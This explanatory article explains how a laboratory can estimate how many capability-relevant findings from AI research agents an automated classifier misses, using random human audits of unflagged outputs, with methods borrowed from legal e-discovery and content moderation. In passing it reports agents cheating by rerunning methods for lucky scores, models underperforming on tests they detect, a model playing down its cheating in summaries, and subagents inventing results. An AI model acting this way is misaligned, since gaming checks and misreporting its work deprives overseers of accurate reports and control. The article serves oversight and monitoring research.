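# Estimating how many capability-relevant findings an automated flag misses, by random human audit of unflagged research outputs

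## What the audit measures and why misses are otherwise invisible

A random audit of unflagged research outputs estimates how many important findings an automated filter has let through unread. It applies where AI agents carry out safety research, meaning research on how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of that work produces findings that could also make AI systems more capable, and a laboratory may want people to look at such findings before anyone publishes or uses them. The agents write more than people can read, so a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) flags the outputs that look relevant to capabilities. Experts read those outputs, and nobody reads the rest. In the audit, experts read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, count those the classifier should have flagged, and use that count to estimate how many it missed in total.

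### How research agents work, and why safety work can advance capabilities

An automated research agent is a language model with tools for writing and running code, searching the literature and storing results. It works in a loop, proposing an idea, coding it, running the experiment, reading the score and trying again. An early example is *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace each, a shared forum, and a server that scored every idea. The agents worked on "weak-to-strong supervision", in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to oversee systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it possibly could. Two human researchers, working from earlier methods, reached 0.23 in seven days. Five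 days later the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

That score measures how well a model performs. A method that gets nearly full performance out of a strong model despite poor teaching would help people oversee future systems, but it would be just as useful to someone who only wanted a stronger model and had only poor training data. The worry stayed theoretical in this instance, because Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no statistically significant improvement. But the researchers were looking for methods that generalise, and a safety method that generalises could matter for capabilities too.

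A larger study, from August 2026, has a less obvious overlap. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten faults of language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users rather than being truthful). For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five wrote a short paper on its proposed method, waited for a monitoring model to approve the code, trained a small model for about half an hour, and posted the score to a forum the others could read. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

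A separate evaluator also tested every trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and it rejected methods that clearly made the model worse. This was sensible for its purpose, but it did not reject methods that made the model better, so a real gain in capability would have passed as an ordinary success. The agents did produce work relevant to capabilities. For example, one agent working on sycophancy added to the shared survey a recipe for keeping a model from forgetting its general abilities during further training, which would be useful to anyone who trains models.

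Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarises a study from November 2026 in which 35 human-run laboratories deployed 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged around 9,500 messages. A determined group of people could still read that much, but a laboratory running thousands of agents could produce far more. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, supposes 10,000 agents that each generate about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly a trillion a day in total. Lermen compares this with 1,000 full-time readers, who get through about 100 million words a day, which leaves a gap of a factor of about ten thousand. The count includes intermediate reasoning that few people would want to read, so the gap for finished reports must be a good deal smaller, but even a much smaller gap could leave most reports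 unread.

### From output to flag

The filter is applied to outputs, such as a research report together with its code and logs. The classifier scores each output for how likely it is to be capability-relevant, that is, to contain a finding that could help make AI systems more capable. The laboratory sets the written criterion for capability relevance and chooses a threshold score. If an output's score reaches the threshold, the classifier flags it and an expert reads it. Otherwise, the output joins the unflagged set and is handled as research normally is. A capability-relevant output in the unflagged set is a miss, or false negative.

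Chen and colleagues ran a similar filter to detect cheating. After each run, a model split the agent's full record into chunks and scored each chunk for suspicion from 1 to 5. Each record received the score of its highest-scoring chunk, and the threshold for flagging was 4. A stronger model then read every flagged record in full, where the pipeline described here would use a person. This process caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 records (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those records. In most of the 39, the agent had only rerun the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

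The 2.4% rate includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. If some of the other 1,562 records contained cheating that scored a 3, the true rate is higher, and the 39 detected cases can't show by how much. A second AI monitor would only partly help, since models from the same family tend to miss the same things. Maier reports such shared blind spots among the 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models.

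### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical quarter, a laboratory's agents produce 20,000 outputs. The classifier flags 600, and experts read all of these and confirm 180 as capability-relevant. The experts have time to read only 400 of the 19,400 unflagged outputs.

The classifier's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are capability-relevant, is 180 out of 600, or 30%. The laboratory cannot calculate its recall, the share of all capability-relevant outputs that the classifier flagged. Recall is 180 divided by the sum of 180 and the number of misses, and the misses are among 19,400 outputs that nobody has opened. Recall would be 100% with no misses and about 15% with a thousand, but the 600 flagged outputs would be the same in both cases.

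Suppose now that someone could see everything, and that the unflagged set holds 49 misses. (Suppose also, for the time being, that the experts' judgments are always right.) The full table would be:

| | Capability-relevant | Not capability-relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 49 | 19,351 | 19,400 |
| Total | 229 | 19,771 | 20,000 |

Four rates come from this table, and it is easy to confuse them:

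- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all outputs that are capability-relevant: 229 / 20,000, about 1.1%.
- The elusion rate is the share of the unflagged set that are misses: 49 / 19,400, about 0.25%.
- Recall is the share of capability-relevant outputs that the classifier flagged: 180 / 229, about 79%.
- The false-negative rate is one minus recall: 49 / 229, about 21%.

The elusion rate divides the 49 misses by the number of unread outputs, nearly all of which are irrelevant. The false-negative rate divides the same 49 misses by all 229 capability-relevant findings, so it is about 85 times larger. A manager could correctly be told that 99.75% of the unread outputs are harmless even though more than one in five capability-relevant findings never reached the experts.

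An audit of the unflagged set estimates the elusion rate directly, and recall follows from it:

recall = confirmed / (confirmed + elusion rate × size of the unflagged set)

In the example the unflagged set is more than a hundred times as large as the number of confirmed findings, so small changes in the elusion rate move recall a long way:

| Misses | Elusion rate | Recall | False-negative rate |
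|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.10% | 90% | 10% |
| 49 | 0.25% | 79% | 21% |
| 180 | 0.93% | 50% | 50% |
| 388 | 2.0% | 32% | 68% |

A random sample of 400 would contain, on average, one of the 49 misses. The experts will therefore find very few, quite possibly none, and a confidence bound is needed to determine which rows of the table that count rules out.

Precision can also rise while recall falls. If the laboratory raises the threshold so that the classifier flags only 200 outputs, and experts confirm 120 of them, precision doubles to 60% and the experts have a third as much to read. But 60 more findings now go unflagged and unread, which raises the number of misses from 49 to 109 and lowers recall from 79% to 52%. Anyone who looks only at flagged outputs would think the filter had improved.

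### Where the method comes from

Lawyers met this problem earlier in American civil lawsuits, where each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. When there are hundreds of thousands of emails, the lawyers search them by computer, and the search may miss relevant ones. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) recounts a study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers on a real case kept searching until they were confident they had found 75% of the relevant documents. The researchers then sampled the documents the search had not retrieved and had the same lawyers judge their relevance. The lawyers had actually found about 20% of the relevant documents. The case concerned a train accident, and the search failed partly because people on the railway's side had written about "the unfortunate incident", which a search for "accident" does not find.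 A classifier that has learned what capability findings usually look like could similarly miss one that an agent describes in other terms.

The word "elusion" entered the legal literature in 2007, and the elusion test has since become routine. The test checks a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over for relevant ones. According to *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, the test is joining or even displacing older checks, partly because estimating recall directly takes so much work when relevant documents are rare. Oard and Webber see the same advantage but warn that in a large collection with few relevant documents, a search could find none of them and still have a low elusion rate.

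Something similar came up in a patent suit between Deal Genius and O2COOL. Favro, an outside expert the court had appointed as special master to settle disputes over evidence, ruled on it in July 2023 in *Order Addressing the Parties’ Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*. Deal Genius had sampled 2,397 of the documents its search left behind and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. That rate implied about 530 misses in the full set of 662,502 documents. But one extra search term had turned up 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro doubted the test because of this, called the low rate potentially "misleading", and ordered Deal Genius to review more documents.

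The 28 documents are weaker evidence than the order suggests, because a properly drawn sample of that size, from a pile that large, would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. Favro's other reason is better. Deal Genius had collected two people's entire mailboxes, so the pile probably held many emails from outside the period in dispute, which would have lowered the elusion rate without making the search any more complete. The same could happen with research agents. If the agents in the running example also filed 20,000 routine logs, none of them relevant or flagged, the elusion rate would halve to 0.12% and recall would stay at 79%. A fixed limit on the elusion rate is therefore risky. Favro mentions 2% as a benchmark on which parties might agree, but in the running example an elusion rate of 2% would mean the classifier had missed two-thirds of the findings.

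In that lawsuit, the sampled set also included documents that reviewers had read and rejected, whereas the unflagged set here excludes the 420 flagged outputs that experts rejected. An audit of the unflagged set will therefore not reveal any outputs that the experts wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* cautions that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling from the documents that reviewers have already judged.

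A similar method developed separately in content moderation. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples the content people see, labels it, and calculates what share broke the rules. The sample can include posts that no user reported and no system detected, which a count of removed posts leaves out. Because Facebook samples views, a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Research outputs have no obvious equivalent of views, and in this example each counts once. Facebook also calls its result "prevalence", although it covers only what reached users and so is closer to the elusion rate defined above. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still reports this figure separately from precision. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of what people saw on Facebook in the second quarter,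 and the overall precision of enforcement at about 91%. Recall cannot be calculated from those two numbers, because neither includes the amount of violating content that Meta removed before anybody saw it.

None of the sources used here is an AI laboratory's audit of unflagged research outputs for capability relevance. The closest is EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), which reports that researchers checked 135 AI-generated papers for a different fault, integrity defects, and found them in 114. The evidence for the method therefore comes from other fields, mainly law and content moderation. The arithmetic carries over unchanged because it depends only on counts, but the reading may differ. Oard and Webber report that lawyers typically need a few minutes per document, and a research report with its code and logs will surely take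 longer. It may also be hard to judge from the text alone. In the 936-agent study, AI referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers only when they ran the code.

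## Writing down what counts as a capability-relevant finding

An expert who opens an unflagged output needs a rule for deciding whether the classifier should have flagged it, and the audit has no answer until the laboratory writes that rule down. Suppose the experts in the running example grade findings as minor, moderate or major, and that the 229 outputs counted so far are those with a moderate or major finding. Moving the line changes every number:

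| What counts | Confirmed among the flagged | Misses | Prevalence | Elusion rate | Recall | Misses expected in a sample of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major only | 40 | 4 | 0.2% | 0.02% | 91% | 0.08 |
| Moderate or major | 180 | 49 | 1.1% | 0.25% | 79% | 1 |
| Minor, moderate or major | 330 | 582 | 4.6% | 3.0% | 36% | 12 |

The classifier and its 600 flags are the same in every row. A looser criterion can only add capability-relevant outputs, so it raises prevalence and, unless the classifier flagged all the additions, the number of misses. Recall can rise or fall, and it falls here because the classifier flags only 22% of the outputs whose only findings are minor. Two laboratories with the same classifier could therefore report 91% and 36% recall if they used different criteria.

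A laboratory could also raise its estimated recall after the audit by deciding that some awkward misses don't count, so it should fix the criterion before anyone draws the sample. Experts should apply the same criterion to the flagged outputs, because the recall formula adds confirmed findings to misses, and the sum is meaningless if the two are judged by different criteria.

### Criteria that already exist

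*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that are a side effect of safety work. For example, a researcher can make a model more truthful by improving its accuracy, which also makes it more capable, or by improving its honesty, which need not make it more capable. The paper includes a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. The questions cover how the work might hasten general capabilities, whether it makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study, and whether it helps with anything on a long list that includes efficiency, reasoning, planning and "researching". A reviewer who took the list literally would count a great many outputs as capability-relevant, since almost any decent tool makes research more efficient.

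Hendrycks and Mazeika don't take it literally themselves. One of their worked examples is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. Its developers modified a standard software library to make a language model generate text faster. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge on the completed sheet that this contributes to capabilities research, but they leave the efficiency box unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups and "the marginal impact was low". That judgment is defensible, but it makes a single box combine whether the change improves capabilities, by how much, and whether it is new.

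In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) sought to replace such arguments with measurements. They collected chat models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks (standard tests) and combined them into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, counting a correlation below 40% as low. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers often use to measure alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. The capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench looks much like another capability test.

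This method rates benchmarks across many models, but an auditor has to rate one output at a time. A training method could improve a safety score that has a low correlation with capability and still make training cheaper. Many outputs contain no benchmark score at all. The correlations are still useful when an agent reports a safety gain on a benchmark that is highly correlated with capability, because the reviewer should then check whether the model simply got better at everything. A more recent survey of failures in AI agents, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than general improvement would predict, so a reviewer can't infer one kind of gain from the other.

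The check that Chen and colleagues used to reject harmful methods comes closer to what an audit needs. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any capability benchmark fell entirely below the base model's. A laboratory could reverse the check and send a reviewer every method whose interval on any benchmark lies entirely above the base model's. This would take almost no extra work where the scores already exist, but it would cover only outputs that train a model, and only the abilities that the benchmarks measure.

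The loosest criterion comes from Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the internal rules of an AI alignment company. Staff mark each project as secret (for named individuals), private (for certain groups) or public. The company is concerned about information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" starts as secret. Conjecture explains that people usually can't tell in advance which leaks would be serious, and that secrets spread easily. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 74%. The company classifies whole projects because people lose track of many small secrets, and it accepts that this keeps more secret than necessary.

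That may be reasonable for deciding whom to tell, but it would make a poor audit criterion. All 20,000 outputs in the running example come from AI research, and an imaginative reviewer could think of a capability use for most of them. The disclosure level also records who may know about a project, not how much the project would help someone build a better model.

### Four questions to answer separately

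*When is AI safety research harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that safety research can improve capabilities by making AI agents better at doing what people want, or by requiring a specific new ability, such as a good model of human psychology. A research agent's finding can also make AI research cheaper without changing any model. Findings meant for protection can still be capability-relevant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives the example of systems that find software vulnerabilities, which could help attackers as well as defenders.

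Reviewers who can only answer yes or no can't record the size of an improvement. A speed-up of 0.1% is real, but they have to either count it the same as a method that halves the cost of training or leave it out.

A more novel finding doesn't necessarily have a larger effect. Chen and colleagues had two additional agents accept only ideas that an AI judge rated as sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. In open-ended tests, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. These are only two cases, but they give no reason to use novelty as a measure of value. Conjecture doesn't require information to be novel to count as hazardous. One of its examples is the company's mere interest in an already published technique for faster training, because news of that interest would draw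 attention to the technique.

One test of whether a finding is capability-relevant is whether other developers could use it. Anthropic applied a test of this kind in November 2026, when the independent evaluator METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that the information was also highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Commercial value and usefulness to other developers often overlap, but a customer list is commercially valuable without making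 anyone's model more capable. The test could also miss findings that only the laboratory itself could use, which may still make its own models more capable.

### A codebook

A codebook is a set of written instructions for assigning labels. The one below is an untested proposal. The reviewer answers the four questions separately and then grades the output by what its finding would do if it were true:

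| Grade | Effect of the finding |
|---|---|
| None | The reviewer can name no way to use it to make AI systems more capable, or it only applies techniques in routine use |
| Minor | It cuts the cost of training, running or developing a model by less than 10% |
| Moderate | It cuts one of those costs by 10% to 50% |
| Major | It cuts one of those costs by more than half, or gives models an important ability they lacked |

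An output counts as capability-relevant if its grade is moderate or major. For a gain in benchmark scores, the reviewer estimates how much extra computing power would have produced the same gain. The cut-offs between grades are arbitrary, and a laboratory could choose others if it does so in advance.

Novelty affects the grade only at the low end of the scale. Code gets no credit for using a routine technique, because otherwise nearly every output would count. New evidence that a neglected published technique works gets full credit. The grade doesn't depend on whether others could use the finding, which the laboratory needs to know later, when it decides who may see the output.

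Some cases will still be unclear, and these rules should settle most of them:

- The reviewer judges what the output contains, including its code and logs, and must name a change that a developer could make because of it. "This might inspire better models" is not enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason in a similar way about adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. Other researchers had used it to improve language models, but the sheet leaves the capability boxes unticked because those improvements were not part of the work under review.
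- The reviewer assumes that a small-scale result will hold at full scale, and records any doubts separately. Anthropic's weak-to-strong method gave no significant improvement on a production model, but a person should still have looked at it, if only to order that test.
- An output with several findings gets the grade of the most serious one.
- A reviewer who can't choose between two grades assigns the higher one and marks it as uncertain.
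- The reviewer judges novelty against what was public when the quarter began, so that identical findings get identical grades. Agents repeat one another a lot. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.
- Nobody changes the rules during an audit. If a change can't wait until the next quarter, the experts regrade everything, including the flagged outputs.

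Some results are hard to grade under these rules. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct ten faults in an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected model came close to the released model's alignment score (65% against 72%) with about 2,400 training examples, whereas the published recipe for one open model, Tülu 3, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A reviewer can name the change a developer might make, which is to train on far less data. But the researchers warn that the result covers only those ten faults, and alignment data is probably a small part of the cost of a large model. A grade of "minor" seems about right, though another expert might reasonably say "moderate", and such disagreement adds error to the audit.

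### Three invented outputs

In one output, an agent trains a model to check each answer against its own working, and the model's rate of deceptive answers falls from 30% to 12%. Its score on a mathematics benchmark also rises by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 8. The reviewer estimates that the same rise would otherwise have taken about 25% more computing power, so the method saves about 20% for equal performance, and the reviewer grades the finding as moderate. The combination of techniques is new, and anyone could follow the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that their work improves safety more than capabilities. This method might well pass that test, but the output would still count as a miss if the classifier didn't flag it.

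Another agent is doing interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. It finds that a fifth of the model's attention heads (components that move information between words) contribute almost nothing, and remarks in an appendix that a design without them might be cheaper to run. The agent has not built this model, but the reviewer can name the change and estimates that it would cut running costs by 15%. The reviewer therefore grades the finding "moderate" and notes that the evidence is thin. If the agent had written only that a better understanding of attention could lead to better designs, the grade would be "none". A classifier could easily miss this output because the rest of the report is about how the model works.

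The last agent tries to make models more honest by training them on a million long debates. It finds no effect on honesty or reasoning at any of three model sizes. A rival who was about to try the same thing could still save perhaps 1% of the cost of developing a model. The grade is minor, so the output doesn't count towards the 229. The result is unusually easy for others to use, because it can be stated in one sentence and needs no code.

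The existing criteria would treat these outputs quite differently:

| Criterion | Deception method | Interpretability result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of general goals, Hendrycks and Mazeika | Counts | Counts | Arguable |
| Benchmark correlation, Ren and colleagues | Depends on the deception benchmark | No score to use | Doesn't count |
| Capability check turned round, after Chen and colleagues | Counts | No trained model to test | Doesn't count |
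| "Could conceivably" help, Conjecture | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Could accelerate other developers, METR | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Codebook, moderate or major | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |

### Broad or narrow

One reason for a broad criterion is Conjecture's point that nobody can reliably tell in advance which findings will matter. Small findings also add up. Ten separate savings of 5% would combine to save 40% if they all worked together, and a laboratory that ignored minor findings would have missed every one. A broad criterion also gives the audit more to find. If only major findings count, a random sample of 400 unflagged outputs will contain none 92% of the time if the flag missed 4, and 43% of the time if it missed 40. The flag's recall is 91% in the first case and 50% in the second, and finding no misses in the sample does little to distinguish them.

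The main drawback of a broad criterion is the extra reading. Under the broadest criterion in the running example, 55% of the flagged outputs are relevant but recall is only 36%. To restore recall to 79%, the experts would have to read at least 1,300 flagged outputs a quarter instead of 600, and probably many more, because precision usually drops as a classifier flags more. Secrecy is another drawback if the laboratory restricts whatever it counts. Conjecture itself says that 99% of ideas are valuable only because people share them, and the METR redactions show how a broad test can remove the evidence that outsiders most need.

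There is also an argument that the typical externality is too small to worry about. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* quotes a simple model by Christiano, an alignment researcher. Let A be the size of the safety field relative to all AI research, B how fast careless safety researchers speed up capabilities relative to people working on capabilities directly, and C the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month relative to the benefit of speeding up safety by a month. A month's work by the safety field then advances capabilities by A × B months, and does more harm than good only if A × B × C exceeds 1. Christiano guesses that A is 1% to 10% and B is about 10%. If both are 10%, the work does more harm than good only if C exceeds 100.

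These guesses describe a field of human researchers. If agents did so much safety work that A reached 50%, C would only have to exceed 20. B is an average, and a narrow criterion will cover most of the harm if most of B comes from a few large findings, but miss nearly all of it if B comes from hundreds of small ones. Nobody seems to have measured which is the case for research agents.

A laboratory can decide which findings count after the audit starts, as long as its experts grade and record every finding, including minor ones. Recording a minor finding takes little extra time once an expert has read the output with its code and logs. With all the grades on file, the laboratory can calculate recall for any of the three lines in the opening table and later give a major miss more weight than a minor one. If the experts record only major findings, a laboratory that changes its mind will have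 to pay them to read everything again.

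## Drawing a random sample from everything the agents produced

Once the criterion is in writing, the laboratory must choose which 400 of the 19,400 unflagged outputs its experts will read. It draws them from a list, called the sampling frame, and an output missing from that list cannot be selected. Levine (2014), in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, gives the example of a pollster who wants to describe all the voters in a state but calls only landlines. A list of the reports that agents submitted would have the same fault, because it would leave out abandoned experiments, runs that crashed halfway through and drafts left in shared folders, any of which could contain a finding.

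### From the list to the 400

The list should therefore come from the systems that start jobs and store files. If those systems started 20,350 jobs and only 20,000 left an output, someone should find out what happened to the other 350.

If a laboratory discards some reports before the classifier sees them, such as very short ones, it should still include them in the unflagged set. Levine makes a similar point about legal review, where lawyers sometimes use a keyword search to shrink a collection before a machine-learning system sorts the rest. Recall must then take account of the documents the search removed. Levine is less strict about categories that are almost certainly irrelevant, such as routine logs. The laboratory can set these aside, provided that someone reads a small random sample of them and reconsiders if even one is relevant. Leaving the logs out also keeps them from diluting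 the elusion rate.

At the end of the quarter, the laboratory freezes the list, stores a copy of every output, and records the classifier's version and threshold. If engineers updated the classifier in week six, the unflagged set contains misses from both versions, and a single elusion rate doesn't describe either one. Running the new version over the whole quarter would measure its performance, but not how many findings the old version had already let through. Keeping a separate list for each version allows the laboratory to estimate both, but splits the 400 readings between them.

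Removing duplicates can change the rate of relevant documents a great deal. In Levine's example, 100,000 of 500,000 documents are relevant, or 20%. Removing duplicates takes out 350,000 irrelevant documents and 50,000 relevant ones, which raises the rate to 50%. Both rates are correct for their own list, so the laboratory has to say which list it used. It also has to handle duplicates the same way in the flagged and unflagged sets. If 20 of the 49 misses were copies of the others, and the laboratory removed copies only from the unflagged set, recall would appear to rise from 79% to 86% even though the classifier was the same. Near-copies should stay on the list, because the small difference between two versions may be the finding.

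A computer then makes the draw with a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the seed and the frozen list can repeat the draw and get the same 400 outputs. An operator could still cheat by trying several seeds and recording the one with the most convenient sample. With 49 misses in the unflagged set, a random sample of 400 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, so an operator who tried three seeds would get at least one sample with no misses about three times in four. The laboratory can prevent this by freezing the list first and then taking the seed from something it doesn't control, such as the next national lottery draw. It should also fix the sample size in advance. Levine rules out reading 400 documents, looking at the result, and then deciding to add another 600.

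Some of the 400 sampled outputs will be hard to judge, because agents can slip into a private shorthand deep in a long run and some code will fail to execute. Replacing these outputs with others could remove the misses the audit is meant to find, since an output that an expert can't understand may well have been hard for the classifier too. Each sampled output also represents 48.5 outputs in the unflagged set. If experts find no misses but can't judge 20 of the 400, the miss rate in the sample could be anywhere from 0% to 5%, and a 5% rate across the unflagged set would mean 970 misses. Each of those 20 is worth several extra hours of review, and any that remain unclear should stay in the results as unresolved.

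Neither the agents nor the people who run them should know which outputs the computer has picked. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. Similarly, an agent or human operator who knew that a report was in the sample could tidy it up or leave something out. The simplest precaution is to draw the sample after the list is frozen, when nobody can change the outputs. The agents may still know that audits take place. If that makes them more careful in all their work, the sample remains representative, but if they knew the selection in advance, the 400 sampled outputs would differ from the other 19,000.

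*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a real audit of about this size. An automated pipeline labelled 19,405 publications, and a human reviewer checked 1,000 of them, drawn in proportion from the collection's two source databases. The reviewer did not see the AI's labels or reasons, a precaution that also suits research outputs. A sample of 1,000 was evidently manageable, but the reviewer had to read only the source text, the name of a variable and some passages of law for each item.

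### Claim, report or full run

In the running example, each output is a report with its code and logs, but a laboratory could choose a smaller or larger unit. Lawyers similarly choose whether to count an email and its attachments as one document or several. Levine warns that the share of relevant documents differs between the two counts, and that an estimate for one is not valid for the other.

The smallest practical unit is a single claim, such as "method A trains 15% faster than method B". Experts can judge a claim more quickly than a whole output, and two experts are more likely to agree about it. But if each output makes 30 claims, the unflagged set contains 582,000 of them. If each of the 49 misses contains one relevant claim, a random sample of 400 claims would contain 0.03 relevant claims on average, whereas a random sample of 400 outputs would contain about one miss. The experts would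 have to judge 12,000 claims to expect to find one relevant claim, and they would often need the rest of the output to make sense of a claim.

A laboratory could save more time by having experts read the reports without the logs, but the agent controls what its report includes. Forkast describes tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model often played down or omitted its cheating in the summaries it wrote for users. Monitors that saw only the model's actions were also considerably less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning, so a laboratory that keeps records of its agents' reasoning should include them in the logs.

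Reports can also leave things out for innocent reasons. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers had agents write two full papers, then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found five cases in which a subagent (an agent working under another) had invented or misrepresented a result. The supervising agent caught all five, so none appeared in the final draft. The agents also dropped their initial bold claims in favour of negative results. This is good scientific practice, but a reader of the finished papers would not have known about the abandoned ideas, and one of those could still help someone build a more capable model.

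What an agent reports also depends on its instructions. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) tested AI systems on documents containing concealed messages. Systems sometimes interpreted a message without telling anyone, and asking for reports changed how often they mentioned what they had found. A laboratory could therefore ask its agents to list any result that might improve capabilities, which would take very little work. The list would help the classifier and the reviewers, but it couldn't replace the logs, because an agent could deliberately omit a result.

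Experts learn the most from reading the full run, though it also takes the longest. At a minimum, they should see everything the classifier saw. If the classifier and the experts both read only reports, they can miss the same finding for the same reason, and the audit will count the output as irrelevant.

Even a full run is too small a unit for some findings, because they combine the work of several agents. Suppose one agent finds a way to shorten training, another finds a way to clean the data, and a third shows that the two work only with a particular model design. Each output might be graded "minor", while the combination halves the cost of training. The chance that a random sample of 400 includes all three outputs is about one in 114,000. It is better to let the expert who reads a sampled output also open the earlier work it builds on, and to count the combined finding once, under the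 latest of the outputs it needs. Each combination then has the same chance of selection as any other miss. This works only if the experts can see the connection, which will be hard if no agent has cited the others.

### When outputs resemble one another

Agents that work on the same problem and read the same forum tend to produce similar work, as happened with the sycophancy methods in the study by Chen and colleagues. Four hundred similar outputs can carry much less information than 400 unrelated ones.

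Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have under simple random sampling. For a sample made up of equal groups, or clusters, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sampled outputs in each cluster. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If outputs in a cluster are no more alike than any others, ρ is 0. If they are all the same, it is 1. When clusters differ in size, the average size usually serves well enough for m.

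Suppose the unflagged outputs come from 1,940 projects with ten outputs each, and the experts read all ten from each of 40 projects. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 400 outputs then give about as much information as 400 / 2.8 = 143 independent ones, and a confidence interval would be about 67% wider than if all 400 were independent. A ρ of 0.2 also means that once an expert finds a miss in a project, each of the other nine outputs has about a 20% chance of being a miss too, compared with 0.25% for an output picked at random from the whole unflagged set.

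Whether a laboratory needs this correction depends on how it draws the sample and what it wants to know. If a computer picks 400 outputs individually at random from the whole list, and the laboratory wants to know how many misses there were this quarter, it can use a sample size of 400 without the correction. Every set of 400 is equally likely, so the chance of finding a given number of misses depends on how many the list contains, not on which projects they come from.

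Sampling whole projects is more likely to overlook misses that are concentrated in a few projects. Suppose all 49 misses lie in five projects. A sample of 400 individual outputs would contain none of them 36% of the time, but a sample of 40 whole projects, with ten outputs each, would contain none 90% of the time. Experts can read faster project by project, because understanding one report helps them get through the other nine. But at a within-project correlation (ρ) of 0.2, they would have to read 2.8 times as many outputs in the same number of hours to match the precision of sampling outputs individually.

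The correction also matters when a laboratory uses this quarter's sample to predict next quarter's misses. A sample of 400 individual outputs would come from about 365 projects, so few would share a project, but many might share a strategy. If the 400 outputs used only 40 strategies, with ten outputs each, they would again provide about as much evidence about future work as 143 independent outputs. One new strategy that the classifier fails to recognise could produce dozens of misses at once.

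Real values of ρ vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each school mathematics problem, made from a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score varied from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time. The value of ρ was 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, it was only 0.037. Applied to a sample of 400 outputs, these values give:

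| Projects | Outputs read per project | Effective outputs, ρ = 0.037 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 200 | 2 | 386 | 333 | 230 |
| 80 | 5 | 348 | 222 | 101 |
| 40 | 10 | 300 | 143 | 52 |
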